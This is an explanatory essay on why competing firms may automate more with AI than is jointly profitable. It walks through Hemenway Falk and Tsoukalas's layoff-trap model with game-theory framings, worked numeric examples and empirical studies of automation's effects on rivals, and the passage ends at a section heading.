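# Why competing firms automate away the wages that pay for their products

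## What is the collective action problem in automation?

An employer deciding whether to replace a worker with a machine or an AI system compares the worker's wage with the price of having the machine do the same work. If the machine is cheaper, the employer keeps the difference. But the worker spends most of that wage at other businesses, such as a landlord, a supermarket, a garage, or a phone company. When the wage stops and nothing replaces it, those businesses lose sales. The employer loses very little, because the worker bought little or none of what the employer sells.

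One firm's decision to automate has no visible effect on the economy, but a collective action problem may arise when a great many firms automate at about the same time. Each firm saves on its own payroll but loses some sales because workers laid off by other firms spend less. All of the firms may then earn less than if they had automated more slowly, yet no firm can improve its position by slowing down alone. The problem may therefore hurt owners, meaning people who hold a claim on a firm's profits, as well as workers.

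The idea is older than AI. In a newsletter essay, *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, Ganz (2026) connects it with Karl Marx and John Maynard Keynes. Marx held that competition forces firms to take steps that make sense for each of them but damage the conditions they all need. Keynes worried about general wage cuts. A single business that cuts wages lowers its costs, but if every business does so, total consumer spending falls. Ganz was responding to *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which the economists Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) turn the argument into a formal model of competing firms.

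In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, do much of the office work that companies used to pay people for, including customer support and software development. Employers also name AI when they cut staff. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count of job cuts that US employers announce, quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles it, who attributed November's rise partly to "companies reorganizing around automation and AI". Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds Challenger's remark that makers of consumer products and insurers now give this reason, as well as technology companies. An employer's stated reason is weak evidence of the cause, since AI is a more flattering explanation than poor sales. Still, some executives expect the practice to spread. Jack Dorsey,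 head of the payments company Block, said while cutting staff in February 2026 that most companies would "reach the same conclusion" within a year. This raises the question of why firms would not hold back if they can see that a wave of layoffs is coming and that they will lose customers because of it.

### Why a shared interest is not enough

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain if they all contributed to a common goal, but each has a reason not to contribute. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest would not necessarily act together to further it, even if they were all rational and agreed about what would be good for them. Social scientists had long assumed that they would. Everyone in the group benefits when it reaches its goal, including those who did nothing to help. A member of a large group therefore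 does best by leaving the effort to others, and if all the members reason this way, nobody makes the effort.

Olson's leading example is an industry of many competing firms. They all want a high price for their product, but each also wants to sell more as long as the price is above the cost of making one more unit. So each expands, and the price falls. If buyers respond only weakly to lower prices, the industry takes in less money than before. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would "lose more than ever", as Olson put it, because it would have fewer goods to sell at the same low price.

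Competing firms all depend on their customers' spending power. A firm that keeps its workers helps maintain that spending power at its own expense, but every business that sells to those workers benefits, including rivals that have laid off their own staff. Economists call such a benefit a public good, which means that if one member of a group has it, nobody can feasibly keep it from the rest. If only one firm keeps its workers, it loses the customers its rivals have laid off, just as those rivals do, and its costs are higher than theirs.

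Olson rejected the idea that foresight would stop firms in a large group from automating. A sensible firm might foresee that if it automates, others will follow and everybody will suffer. But where there are many firms, nobody notices what one of them does, so the others won't change their plans whether it automates or holds back.

The reply is much stronger when there are few firms. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, calculates that a member who acts alone for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while in a group of a million the member gets a millionth. Two large firms are each affected by what the other does, so they have good reason to bargain. The only other solution Olson allowed was what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a particular member has contributed. Taxes are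 the compulsory version, and Olson pointed out that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism.

The firms' common interest also differs from the public interest. Olson noted that a tariff can be a public good for the industry it protects and a burden on that industry's customers. Restraint in automation could likewise raise all firms' profits while keeping prices higher for buyers.

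Economists also describe the employer's decision as having an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others, so that the person deciding has no reason to count it. Air pollution is a familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats it as an instance of Olson's logic, because a driver has the full use of the car but breathes only a tiny share of its exhaust. In automation, the demand loss is the spending on an industry's products that disappears when a machine takes over one task. The demand externality is the part of that loss that falls on firms other than the one that automated.

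### Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination failures

Two terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, help state the firms' predicament more exactly. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If every player has a dominant strategy, those strategies together form a Nash equilibrium. But many games have an equilibrium in which no player has a dominant strategy, and each player's choice is best only because of what the others are doing.

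The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which dominant strategies lead everyone to a bad result. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and they do worse than if both had stayed silent.

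If two firms replace the prisoners and each has two choices, the game depends entirely on how each firm ranks the four possible outcomes. The table compares the prisoner's dilemma with a different game, the stag hunt.

| One firm's ranking | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It automates, the other holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | It automates, the other holds back |
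| Third | Both automate | Both automate |
| Worst | It holds back, the other automates | It holds back, the other automates |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains by automating whether or not the other firm does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player knows its own payoffs. Better forecasts of what rivals will do therefore do not help, and neither do non-binding talks. The same logic applies to many firms if each does better by automating however many others hold back, while all of them do better when more hold back.

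The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but can each catch a rabbit alone. The textbook *Social Dilemmas* describes one hunter waiting in hiding, with a rabbit in view, unsure whether his partner is still driving the stag towards him. Waiting is best if the partner is still doing so, but catching the rabbit is best if the partner has given up. The game has two equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on whether they trust each other.

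A coordination failure occurs when an economy gets stuck in an equilibrium that everyone likes less than another available one, because nobody gains by moving alone. The standard analysis, *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988), shows that several equilibria can exist only if the players' choices reinforce one another, so that each player wants to do more of something when others do more of it.

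Economists disagree about which game describes automation. In the main version of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, automating is a dominant strategy, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes conditions under which automation is instead a coordination game, where a firm prefers to keep its workers as long as enough other firms keep theirs, but prefers to automate once the others' layoffs have shrunk the market. In that case, a believable assurance that other firms will keep their staff can be enough to stop a firm from automating. The same assurance would not stop a firm in a prisoner's dilemma, because its most profitable outcome is to automate while the others hold back.

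The two problems can also occur together. Cooper and John found that even the best equilibrium of a coordination game generally falls short of what the players could achieve jointly, because each player still ignores how its choices affect the others.

The two-choice table leaves out that firms choose how much to automate, and the best amount for all of them together may be more than zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that overgrazing ruins a shared pasture, but a pasture with no cows isn't ideal either. The joint optimum is the level of automation that maximizes the firms' total profit. The over-automation gap is the difference between that level and the level firms reach in equilibrium.

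### Tasks, wages and spending

Economists usually describe the level of automation in terms of tasks. In this view, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas adopt from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, work consists of many separate tasks, and firms move them one by one from workers to machines, starting with those where machines have the greatest advantage. A firm's automation rate is the share of its tasks that machines or AI do. Its cost saving on a task is the wage for that task minus the cost of having AI do it.

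Automating a task does not always eliminate a job. An accountant whose software takes over data entry may stay on and do other work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas simplify by assuming that each automated task displaces one worker, which ties layoffs more closely to automation than they are in real workplaces. New kinds of work also appear, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect, and in the past this has largely made up for the tasks that machines took over. The income replacement rate is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, through either new jobs or transfers such as unemployment benefits. If they recover all of their lost wages, their spending need not fall.

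Much of the money a firm saves by automating becomes profit, which its owners can spend. The argument therefore depends on the people who gain income spending it differently from the people who lose it. The propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption, and it tends to be higher for workers than for owners, who are on the whole richer. When a dollar passes from a worker to an owner, consumer spending falls by the difference between their propensities. It also matters where people spend the money. In Banerjee and Wang's model, no income disappears from the economy, but owners and distant AI suppliers spend theirs outside the local market in which the automating firms sell.

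The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and salaries. Automation can lower it by moving income from wages to profits. Workers can still have more to spend when their share falls, if national income grows fast enough.

### Three claims about harm to owners

The claim that automation will hurt the firms that carry it out can mean three different things, depending on what is being compared. Writers often make the claim without specifying the comparison, but an argument for one meaning is not an argument for the others.

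The weakest claim is that firms end up worse off than if they had coordinated. This requires a demand externality and firms that act in their own interest despite it. It is compatible with a boom in profits. If automation doubles profits where a slower pace would have tripled them, the firms have a collective action problem even though their owners are much richer than before.

The claim that firms end up worse off than before automation is stronger than the claim that they earn less than they would have under joint restraint. It is true only if the sales they lose together outweigh everything they save, after paying to install the new systems. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat it as a separate result. In the simplest case of their model, where every task is equally easy to automate, it holds only if the cost saving on a task is smaller than the demand loss. They are less careful in their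 abstract, where they write that the loss from over-automation "harms both workers and firm owners". A reader could easily take this to mean that profits drop below their old level, but the general result behind it compares owners' earnings with what they would have been under joint restraint. Ganz goes from "rational for each company" to "disastrous" for all of them in a single sentence, without addressing how large the lost sales are relative to the savings.

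If firms are poorer than they were before automation, then a better joint choice was available to them, provided they could still have left things as they were. But firms can automate more than is best for them as a group without ending up poorer than before.

The claim that owners lose in the long run depends on more than a single round of decisions. Profits might rise at first, while laid-off workers live on savings and severance pay, and fall later when that money runs out. Or they might dip and recover as people find new work. This claim is also about people rather than firms, unlike the other two. Most large owners hold shares in many companies, so an investor who loses money on a supermarket chain may make back more than that on the company that sells the chain AI.

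## Why does each firm automate when all would earn more by holding back?

A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages but loses some sales. Whether it comes out ahead depends on the size of each amount and on how many other firms share the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this with little more than school algebra. They assume that every firm can see exactly how much spending each layoff removes, so no firm in the model automates by mistake.

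Depending on the numbers, profits may end up below their starting level, or only below what they would have been if all the firms had held back. In some cases, the firms together earn the most by automating everything, so they have no collective action problem, even if their workers are worse off.

### How the model works

The model describes one industry with N equal firms. Each firm has the same number of tasks, and at the start one worker does each task at a wage w. Then AI becomes available that can do any task at a lower cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. All the firms choose their automation rates, α, once and at the same time.

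In the basic version, AI does each task exactly as well as the worker did, so automating doesn't change how much a firm produces. This leaves only two effects to compare, lower costs and lower spending.

Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα, so the integration cost rises from almost nothing for the first task to k for the last. Averaged over all the firm's tasks, automated or not, integration costs are kα²/2 per task.

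On the demand side, workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Since a displaced worker recovers a share η of the old wage, the demand loss from automating one task is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Owners spend none of their profits on these products, an assumption that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax later in the paper. Buyers from outside the industry spend the same amount whatever the firms do.

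All N firms sell at the same price and produce the same amount, so each takes in an equal share of what buyers spend. When one firm automates a task, buyers spend ℓ less, but that firm's revenue falls by only ℓ/N. Its rivals lose the rest, which is the externality. This split doesn't depend on which firm employed the worker or where the worker used to shop.

The table gives the values of these quantities in two worked examples. In the first, AI can take over every task equally easily. The second uses Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative values, with the wage set to 1.

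| Symbol | Meaning | Example without integration costs | The paper's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for a task | 100 | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 40 | 0.3 |
| s | Cost saving, w − c | 60 | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of workers' income spent on the industry's products | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that workers recover | 0 | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Demand loss, λ(1 − η)w | 80 | 0.35 |
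| k | Cost of integrating the last task | 0 | 1 |

### Two firms, then ten

Suppose the industry has two firms with one worker each, and outside buyers spend 200 on its products. The 200 affects each firm's profit but not its decision.

If both firms keep their workers, each worker spends 80 on the industry's products and outside buyers spend 200, for a total of 360. Each firm takes in 180, pays a wage of 100 and makes a profit of 80. If one firm automates, its former worker stops buying and total spending drops to 280, so each firm takes in 140. The firm with AI pays 40 for it and makes a profit of 100, while the firm with a worker still pays 100 and makes 40. If both automate, only the outside buyers are left. Each firm takes in 100, pays 40 and makes 60.

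| One firm's profit (change from the start) | The other keeps its worker | The other automates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its worker | 80 (0) | 40 (−40) |
| It automates | 100 (+20) | 60 (−20) |

Automating adds 20 to a firm's profit whether or not its rival automates. The firm saves 60 and loses 40 in sales, which is its half of the 80 that its former worker no longer spends. If the rival automates, the firm loses 40 whatever it does itself. So both automate and earn 60 each, when they could have earned 80 each by holding back. A firm that held back would give up 20 to spare its rival a loss of 40.

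With ten firms, each has a stronger incentive to automate. A firm that automates still saves 60, but it bears only 8, a tenth of the demand loss it causes. If it is the only one to automate, it gains 52 and each of the other nine loses 8. If all ten automate, each ends up 20 below its starting profit, as with two firms. A firm that held out while the other nine automated would end up 72 below. However many others automate, a firm earns 52 more by automating than by holding back.

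The ten-firm example also shows why the first results from automation can mislead. When seven firms have automated, each of the seven still makes 4 more in profit than at the start, because the three that kept their workers bear much of the loss. Once an eighth firm automates, every firm's profit is lower than at the start. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude more generally that the returns a single firm observes overstate the returns to the economy, because they leave out the spending that all the firms remove together.

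### When cheap AI ends the dilemma

As long as AI can take over every task equally easily, two conditions have to hold for the firms to be in a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by automating and all end up below their starting profits. Automating must pay for a firm acting alone, so the saving has to exceed the firm's own share of the demand loss. And automating must not pay for all of them together, so the saving has to be smaller than the whole demand loss:

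ℓ/N < s < ℓ

It helps to restate this in terms of the price of AI. One can work out from the paper's formulas that s is smaller than ℓ only if

c/w > 1 − λ(1 − η)

In the example, the dilemma arises only if AI costs more than 20 for a job that pays 100. At a cost of 10, each firm saves 90 per task, which is more than the 80 lost in sales. If both firms automate, each makes 10 more than at the start, and no agreement between them could raise their profits further, though their workers lose all their wages. Even free AI would not bring the dilemma back, because the saving would equal the whole wage, and workers cannot spend more than that on the industry's products.

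AI can also be too expensive for the dilemma to arise. If it costs 70, the saving is 30. With two firms, a firm that automated alone would save 30 but lose 40 in sales, so both keep their workers. With ten firms, each loses only 8 in sales by its own automation, so all of them automate and each ends up 50 poorer than if none had. Firms automate when there are more than ℓ/s of them. Here ℓ/s is about 2.7, so adding a third firm would be enough.

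Without integration costs, the strict dilemma arises only if AI is cheap enough for each firm to gain by automating, but too expensive for the savings to make up for the customers the firms lose between them. The paper's illustrative values do not meet this requirement. If half of workers' income goes to the industry and 30% of lost wages are recovered, AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas put it at 30%. With those values and no integration costs, full automation would raise every firm's profit and be the joint optimum.

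### When some tasks are harder to automate

Integration costs change this result, because they make it sensible for firms to stop partway. The change in a firm's profit since before anyone automated, for each of its tasks, is

sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

where α is the firm's own automation rate and ᾱ is the average rate of all the firms, including its own. The firm gains the saving on the tasks it automates, loses revenue in line with what the whole industry does, and pays for integration.

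Now let the firm consider automating slightly more. It gains s on the next task. Its own rate makes up only one part in N of the average, so it loses ℓ/N in revenue. It also pays kα to integrate the task. It goes on until the gain no longer covers the two costs:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0

This gives an automation rate of α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

This condition does not depend on the other firms' automation rates, so the choice is a dominant strategy. Rivals' automation lowers the firm's revenue, but it doesn't change what the firm would save or lose by automating its own next task. The result depends on each layoff removing the same amount of spending, however many came before it. Banerjee and Wang's coordination game uses different assumptions.

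Someone who set a single rate for all the firms, in order to maximize their total profit, would count the whole demand loss and not just one firm's share of it. The condition would be s − ℓ − kα = 0, and the joint optimum is therefore (s − ℓ)/k. Subtracting this from the rate that firms choose for themselves gives the over-automation gap:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

A larger cost saving raises the equilibrium automation rate and the joint optimum by the same amount, because each firm already counts the whole saving. The gap between them therefore comes from the part of the demand loss that firms ignore. Each firm ignores half of the loss when there are two firms, nine tenths when there are ten, and practically all of it when there are very many.

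A monopolist would take all of the lost demand into account, which sets this argument apart from other reasons for thinking that firms automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the model closest to theirs is one by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi. In that model, the problem is that laid-off workers cannot borrow enough to get by while they look for new work. Even a monopolist would automate too much in that case, because the harm falls on workers and not on the firm's sales.

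Firms that automate can also harm each other in ways besides reducing demand. In *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), firms' separate decisions raise capital's share of national income, and with it the risk that workers will revolt. A government acting for capital owners would prefer to limit automation for this reason. It could also pay workers off or repress them, which would allow more automation, and in most of the paper's cases it chooses repression. In both models, owners would want a limit on automation that no single firm has a reason to observe, but in this one the harm does not depend on customers' spending.

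### How much of the gain is left

With the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose for illustration, firms would jointly earn the most by automating 35% of tasks. The table shows the equilibrium for industries of different sizes, calculated from their formulas. The last two columns are in wages per 100 tasks, so workers' income was 100 before any firm automated.

| Number of firms | Automation rate | Gap (percentage points) | Change in profit | Workers' income |
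|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 | +4.6 | 63.3 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 31.5 | +1.2 | 53.5 |
| Very many | 70% | 35 | 0 | 51 |

In an industry with very many firms, the automation rate is twice what would be best for them. The firms replace 70% of their workers, but competition leaves their profits exactly where they started. If they all stopped at 35%, they would gain the equivalent of 6.1 wages per 100 tasks.

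The profit that firms forgo grows with the square of the gap. With two firms, the gap is half as wide as with very many firms, and the forgone profit is a quarter as large. With ten firms, it is about four fifths as large. A little over-automation therefore costs firms very little, and the loss becomes serious only when the gap is wide.

That profits end up exactly where they began is an accident of the chosen values. If we put the equilibrium rate back into the formula for profit, the change for each task comes to

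(α/2) × [s − ℓ(2 − 1/N)]

So when firms stop short of full automation, they fall below their starting profits only if s < ℓ(2 − 1/N). With very many firms, the saving must be less than twice the demand loss. In the illustration, the saving of 0.7 is exactly twice the demand loss of 0.35, which puts it on the border.

Small changes in the price of AI therefore decide whether automation leaves owners richer or poorer. If AI cost half the wage instead of 30% of it, firms in a market with very many competitors would automate 50% of their tasks and end up 5 wages per 100 tasks below their starting profits. If it cost a fifth of the wage, they would automate 80% and end up 4 wages above. In both cases they would automate 35 percentage points more of their tasks than would maximize their joint profits. A firm's accounts might show no sign of a problem in the second case, although joint restraint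 would have raised its gain from 4 wages to about 10.

Integration costs matter just as much. The formula for the gap has k in the denominator, so the gap widens as AI becomes easier to install, but only until firms reach the 100% limit on automation. If k falls from 1 to 0.7, very many firms automate everything, while the joint optimum rises only to 50%, so the gap reaches 50 points. As k falls further, the gap shrinks, because the joint optimum keeps rising and the firms have nothing left to automate. At k = 0.5 the joint optimum is 70%, and firms make 10 wages per 100 tasks more than before they automated, compared with the 12.25 more they could have made together. At k = 0.35 the joint optimum is also full automation, so the gap disappears. In this model, then, if AI becomes both cheap and easy to install, firms lose less and less by failing to hold back, but their workers are worse off.

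The share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, λ, is harder to estimate. A value of 0.5 is far too high for a single trade, since hardly anyone spends half their income on groceries or phone service. It makes sense only if "industry" means a large part of the consumer economy, such as all the shops, landlords and service businesses in a country. Tsoukalas also seems to think of it this way. In *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, an article on the human resources news site HRD, he says the lost demand "gets spread thin across the entire economy". If so, the number of firms is enormous, and the last row of the table applies.

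For a narrow industry, the model gives a much smaller effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. But customer support workers account for little of the spending on customer support, so when they lose their jobs, the industry's own firms lose few sales. For such an industry, λ is close to zero. Supermarkets and garages would lose the sales instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, and they conclude that a model of a single industry understates the problem. They are right about the total damage, but this spillover also means that the firms that automate may not be the ones whose profits fall. Even a monopolist would ignore most of the harm, because it would fall on other industries.

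### Why owners do not gain what workers lose

Automation benefits owners at workers' expense until it reaches the level that maximizes the firms' combined profits. Automation beyond that level makes both owners and workers worse off.

With very many firms and the same illustrative values, raising the automation rate from 35% to 70% eliminates 35 wages for every 100 tasks. The firms pay AI suppliers 10.5 and spend about 18.4 on integration, which is expensive because the easy tasks are already automated, so their costs fall by only 6.1. The workers who lose these jobs recover 10.5 wages elsewhere, which leaves their income 24.5 lower. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so its sales fall by about 12.2 and its profits by 6.1.

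Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a deadweight loss, the economists' term for a loss that benefits no one. No later payment from owners to workers could make up for it, because the owners have no gain to pay from. The industry makes no more goods at 70% than at 35%. It has bought and installed AI systems to free workers whose time then goes largely unused.

If displaced workers found new work that restored their full wages, firms acting separately would choose the level of automation that earns them the most together. If the workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each would receive only a small part of the extra spending it caused. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, since workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

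The joint optimum is based only on profits, so even owners who did not care about workers would want less automation than they get. Anyone who gives some weight to workers' income would want less still. With the illustrative values, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income at half a dollar of profit would allow no automation. Each automated task takes 0.7 of a wage from workers, which the planner counts as a loss of 0.35, and even the easiest task to automate adds only 0.35 to the firms' joint profit.

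The calculation behind this verdict counts only the money incomes of workers and owners. It leaves out everyone else, including AI suppliers and the industry's other customers. Those customers gain from automation because output stays the same while spending falls, which lowers the price. In the two-firm example, each firm's output sells for 180 at the start and for 100 once both have automated. The outside buyers spend 200 in either case, which buys 56% of the industry's goods at first and all of them after automation.

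These buyers therefore gain part of what the firms lose, and to that extent "deadweight loss" is too strong a term. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point about more productive AI, noting that falling prices let each dollar buy more than their measure records. Workers still end up with fewer of the industry's goods, because their spending falls by more than the price does. But retired people on fixed pensions who buy from these firms would be better off if the firms did not hold back.

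## What makes the problem larger or smaller?

The over-automation gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms and with the demand loss from each automated task. Both change as automation spreads, because new firms enter, wages fall, and displaced workers find other jobs. AI also improves, which gives firms another reason to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that none of these changes removes the gap unless displaced workers recover all the income they lost, although economists usually expect some of them to correct this kind of problem.

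### The number of firms

More competition makes the problem larger, because each additional competitor reduces an automating firm's own share of the lost sales. This differs from competition's usual effect, which is to discipline firms by taking business from those that waste money or overcharge.

Most of the effect comes from the first few competitors. With the illustrative values used earlier, adding a second firm to a monopoly raises the automation rate by 17.5 percentage points, but adding an eleventh firm to ten raises it by only 0.3. Under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula, an industry of ten firms already has nine tenths of the largest possible gap, although they expect the worst trouble in fragmented industries. Mergers would therefore help little unless they left almost no competitors. They could also hurt buyers, because a real monopolist can raise its price by producing less.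 The model leaves this out because it fixes how much each firm produces.

Cheaper AI lowers ℓ/s, the number of firms above which automation starts. If AI were free, this threshold would be at most one, so any market with two or more firms would automate.

### Better AI and the race for customers

In the basic model, AI produces no more than a worker. If it produces more, a firm that automates has more to sell and wins a larger share of what buyers spend, which gives it a reason to automate beyond the cost saving.

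In the earlier example of two firms where AI costs 70, neither firm automates because it would save 30 but lose 40 in sales. If AI produces 20% more than a worker, a firm that automates alone still reduces total spending from 360 to 280, but it makes 1.2 of every 2.2 units sold, so it takes in 153 instead of the 140 it would get if AI only matched a worker's output.

| One firm's profit | The other keeps its worker | The other automates |
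|---|---|---|
| It keeps its worker | 80 | 27 |
| It automates | 83 | 30 |

Automating now adds about 3 to a firm's profit whatever its rival does, so both automate. The sales each hoped to win from the other cancel out, and each earns 30 instead of 80. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

Better AI does not change the joint optimum in this model, because buyers spend the same total amount however much the firms produce. If output rises by 20%, the price falls to match, so buyers get more for the same money. In the example, outside buyers get 1.1 units for their 200 at the start and 2.4 units once both firms have automated. For this reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that better AI makes society as a whole worse off.

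The result also assumes a fixed income replacement rate. If a more productive economy created better jobs for displaced workers, the demand loss would shrink, and better AI could then narrow the gap. Lower prices could also help if they attracted spending that would otherwise have gone to something else.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, describes a similar race. The freelancers adopt generative AI to keep up, but their competitors and clients have the same tools, which make the work look easier and lower what it pays. None of the freelancers said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. This is consistent with each person having a tiny effect on the market, although the evidence comes from interviews, not price records.

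### What happens to an adopter's rivals

The most detailed measurements of how automating firms take business from others predate generative AI. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought industrial robots, but they were mostly large and employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers. The adopters' value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew by about 20% more than that of other firms in the same industry and area, and their total hours of work grew by about 11% more.

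To see what happened to competitors, the economists measured how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% for every 10 percentage points of robot adoption among its competitors. Its value added fell by 2.1%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In an industry with average adoption, the adopters' new jobs added 0.7% to employment and their competitors' losses subtracted 3.9%, a net fall of 3.2%.

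These figures support the market-share motive. Adopters that exported also cut their prices, which suggests that customers switched to the cheaper producer. But firms that were about to grow anyway may have been more likely to buy robots, so the robots may not explain all of the difference. The study also could not detect the demand externality, because it compares firms with and without robot-owning competitors, and a general fall in workers' spending would hurt both groups alike. It could not show the gains cancelling out either, since 99% of the firms bought no robots.

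The closest equivalent for generative AI is *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), a study of a large online marketplace for stock images. In December 2022 the marketplace began to admit AI-generated images, except in some categories, such as pictures containing brand names. The study compared the categories that allowed AI-generated images with those that did not. In the categories that allowed them, the number of active sellers rose by 88% and the number of images sold rose by 39%. The number of sellers who did not use AI fell by 23%, and their sales fell too. According to *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), most sellers were individuals or very small firms, so this market comes close to the model's case of very many competitors.

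As in the Red Queen effect, each image became less likely to sell as the number of images grew. But the market expanded, which cannot happen in the model because it assumes buyers' spending is fixed. Lower prices cannot explain the expansion, because the marketplace charges the same for every image. Goldberg and Lam found that variety and quality improved.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* studies Pixiv, a platform for anime- and manga-style art, and also finds losses among creators who did not take up AI. It reports that illustrators posted less after the launch of an image generator, and that viewers bookmarked their work less often. The declines were smaller for comic artists, who need a consistent style from one picture to the next.

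A firm can lose work to a rival without losing money. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) found that demand for US legal services grew faster at lower-priced firms, and that firms with less revenue per lawyer reported using AI more. Yet the largest firms' revenue rose by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, suggest this is because the most price-sensitive clients leave first, so an expensive firm can charge the remaining ones more. Much of the shift towards cheaper firms began before generative AI.

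Large companies show less evidence of adopters taking sales from other firms. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used executives' calls with investors to identify listed firms that had adopted AI. They matched 1,296 of them with similar firms in the same broad sector that had not. From late 2022, the adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly, but their revenue growth did not differ measurably. If adopters had taken many sales from the matched firms, a revenue gap should have opened between them. However, firms in the same broad sector may not compete for the same customers.

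Firms may also respond when they learn that rivals are automating. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which researchers told Italian manufacturers how many of their peers had adopted new technologies. Firms that were told this planned to use more robots but barely changed their plans for AI. The AI result fits the basic model, in which a firm's best choice does not depend on what others do. But about half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, so fewer firms could add it to their plans.

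### New firms and the threat of automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let firms decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market before they choose how much to automate. If entry is cheap, enough firms enter to make automation profitable, and they automate too much, as before. Low profits usually drive some firms out of a market, but in this case they don't leave so few that each one feels the harm it causes.

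If entry is somewhat more expensive, the prospect of automation can keep new firms out. Suppose each firm has one worker, who earns 100 and spends all of it on the industry's products. AI costs 60, every task is equally easy to automate, and outside buyers spend 600. With two firms, automating would save a firm 40 but cost it 50 in sales, so both keep their workers and make a profit of 300 each. With three firms, automating would cost a firm only 33 in sales, so all three would automate and make 140 each. If entry costs 180, a third firm therefore stays out, although it would enter if all three firms would keep their workers and make 200 each. The two existing firms keep their workers and their high profits, but buyers have fewer firms to choose from.

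This barrier disappears if some tasks are harder to automate than others. A third firm would then lead the others to automate somewhat more rather than everything at once, so profits would not drop suddenly.

AI may also make it cheaper to start a firm, which the model does not consider. The OECD (2025) suggests that AI could lower barriers to entry and let firms survive at a smaller size. The many new sellers on the stock-image marketplace are consistent with this. More firms would widen the gap, but only slightly in a market that already has ten.

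### Falling wages

When firms lay people off, more workers compete for the remaining jobs and wages tend to fall. This makes workers cheaper relative to AI, so firms have less reason to replace them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, this is one of the main forces that limit automation.

Lower wages reduce the saving from automation faster than they reduce the demand loss. In the earlier example, AI costs 40 and workers spend 80% of their pay on the industry's products. If layoffs elsewhere push the wage down from 100 to 60, the saving on a task falls by two thirds, from 60 to 20, while the demand loss falls by only 40%, from 80 to 48. In an industry with two firms, each would bear half of that loss, so both would now keep their workers rather than lose 24 in sales to save 20. With three firms, each would lose only 16, so all of them would still automate.

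A fall in wages raises the number of firms needed to trigger the problem. It also narrows the gap, since lower-paid workers have less spending to lose, but does not eliminate it, because each firm still bears only its own share of the loss. When the industry's own layoffs lower wages, the fall can slow automation but cannot prevent it from starting.

Wages could fall so far that automation is no longer profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution" because workers would then earn little more than the cost of the machines. The term certainly fits for workers, but owners might gain. In the two-firm example, cutting both workers' pay from 100 to 60 lowers each firm's costs by 40 and its revenue by only 32.

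### When displaced workers earn more

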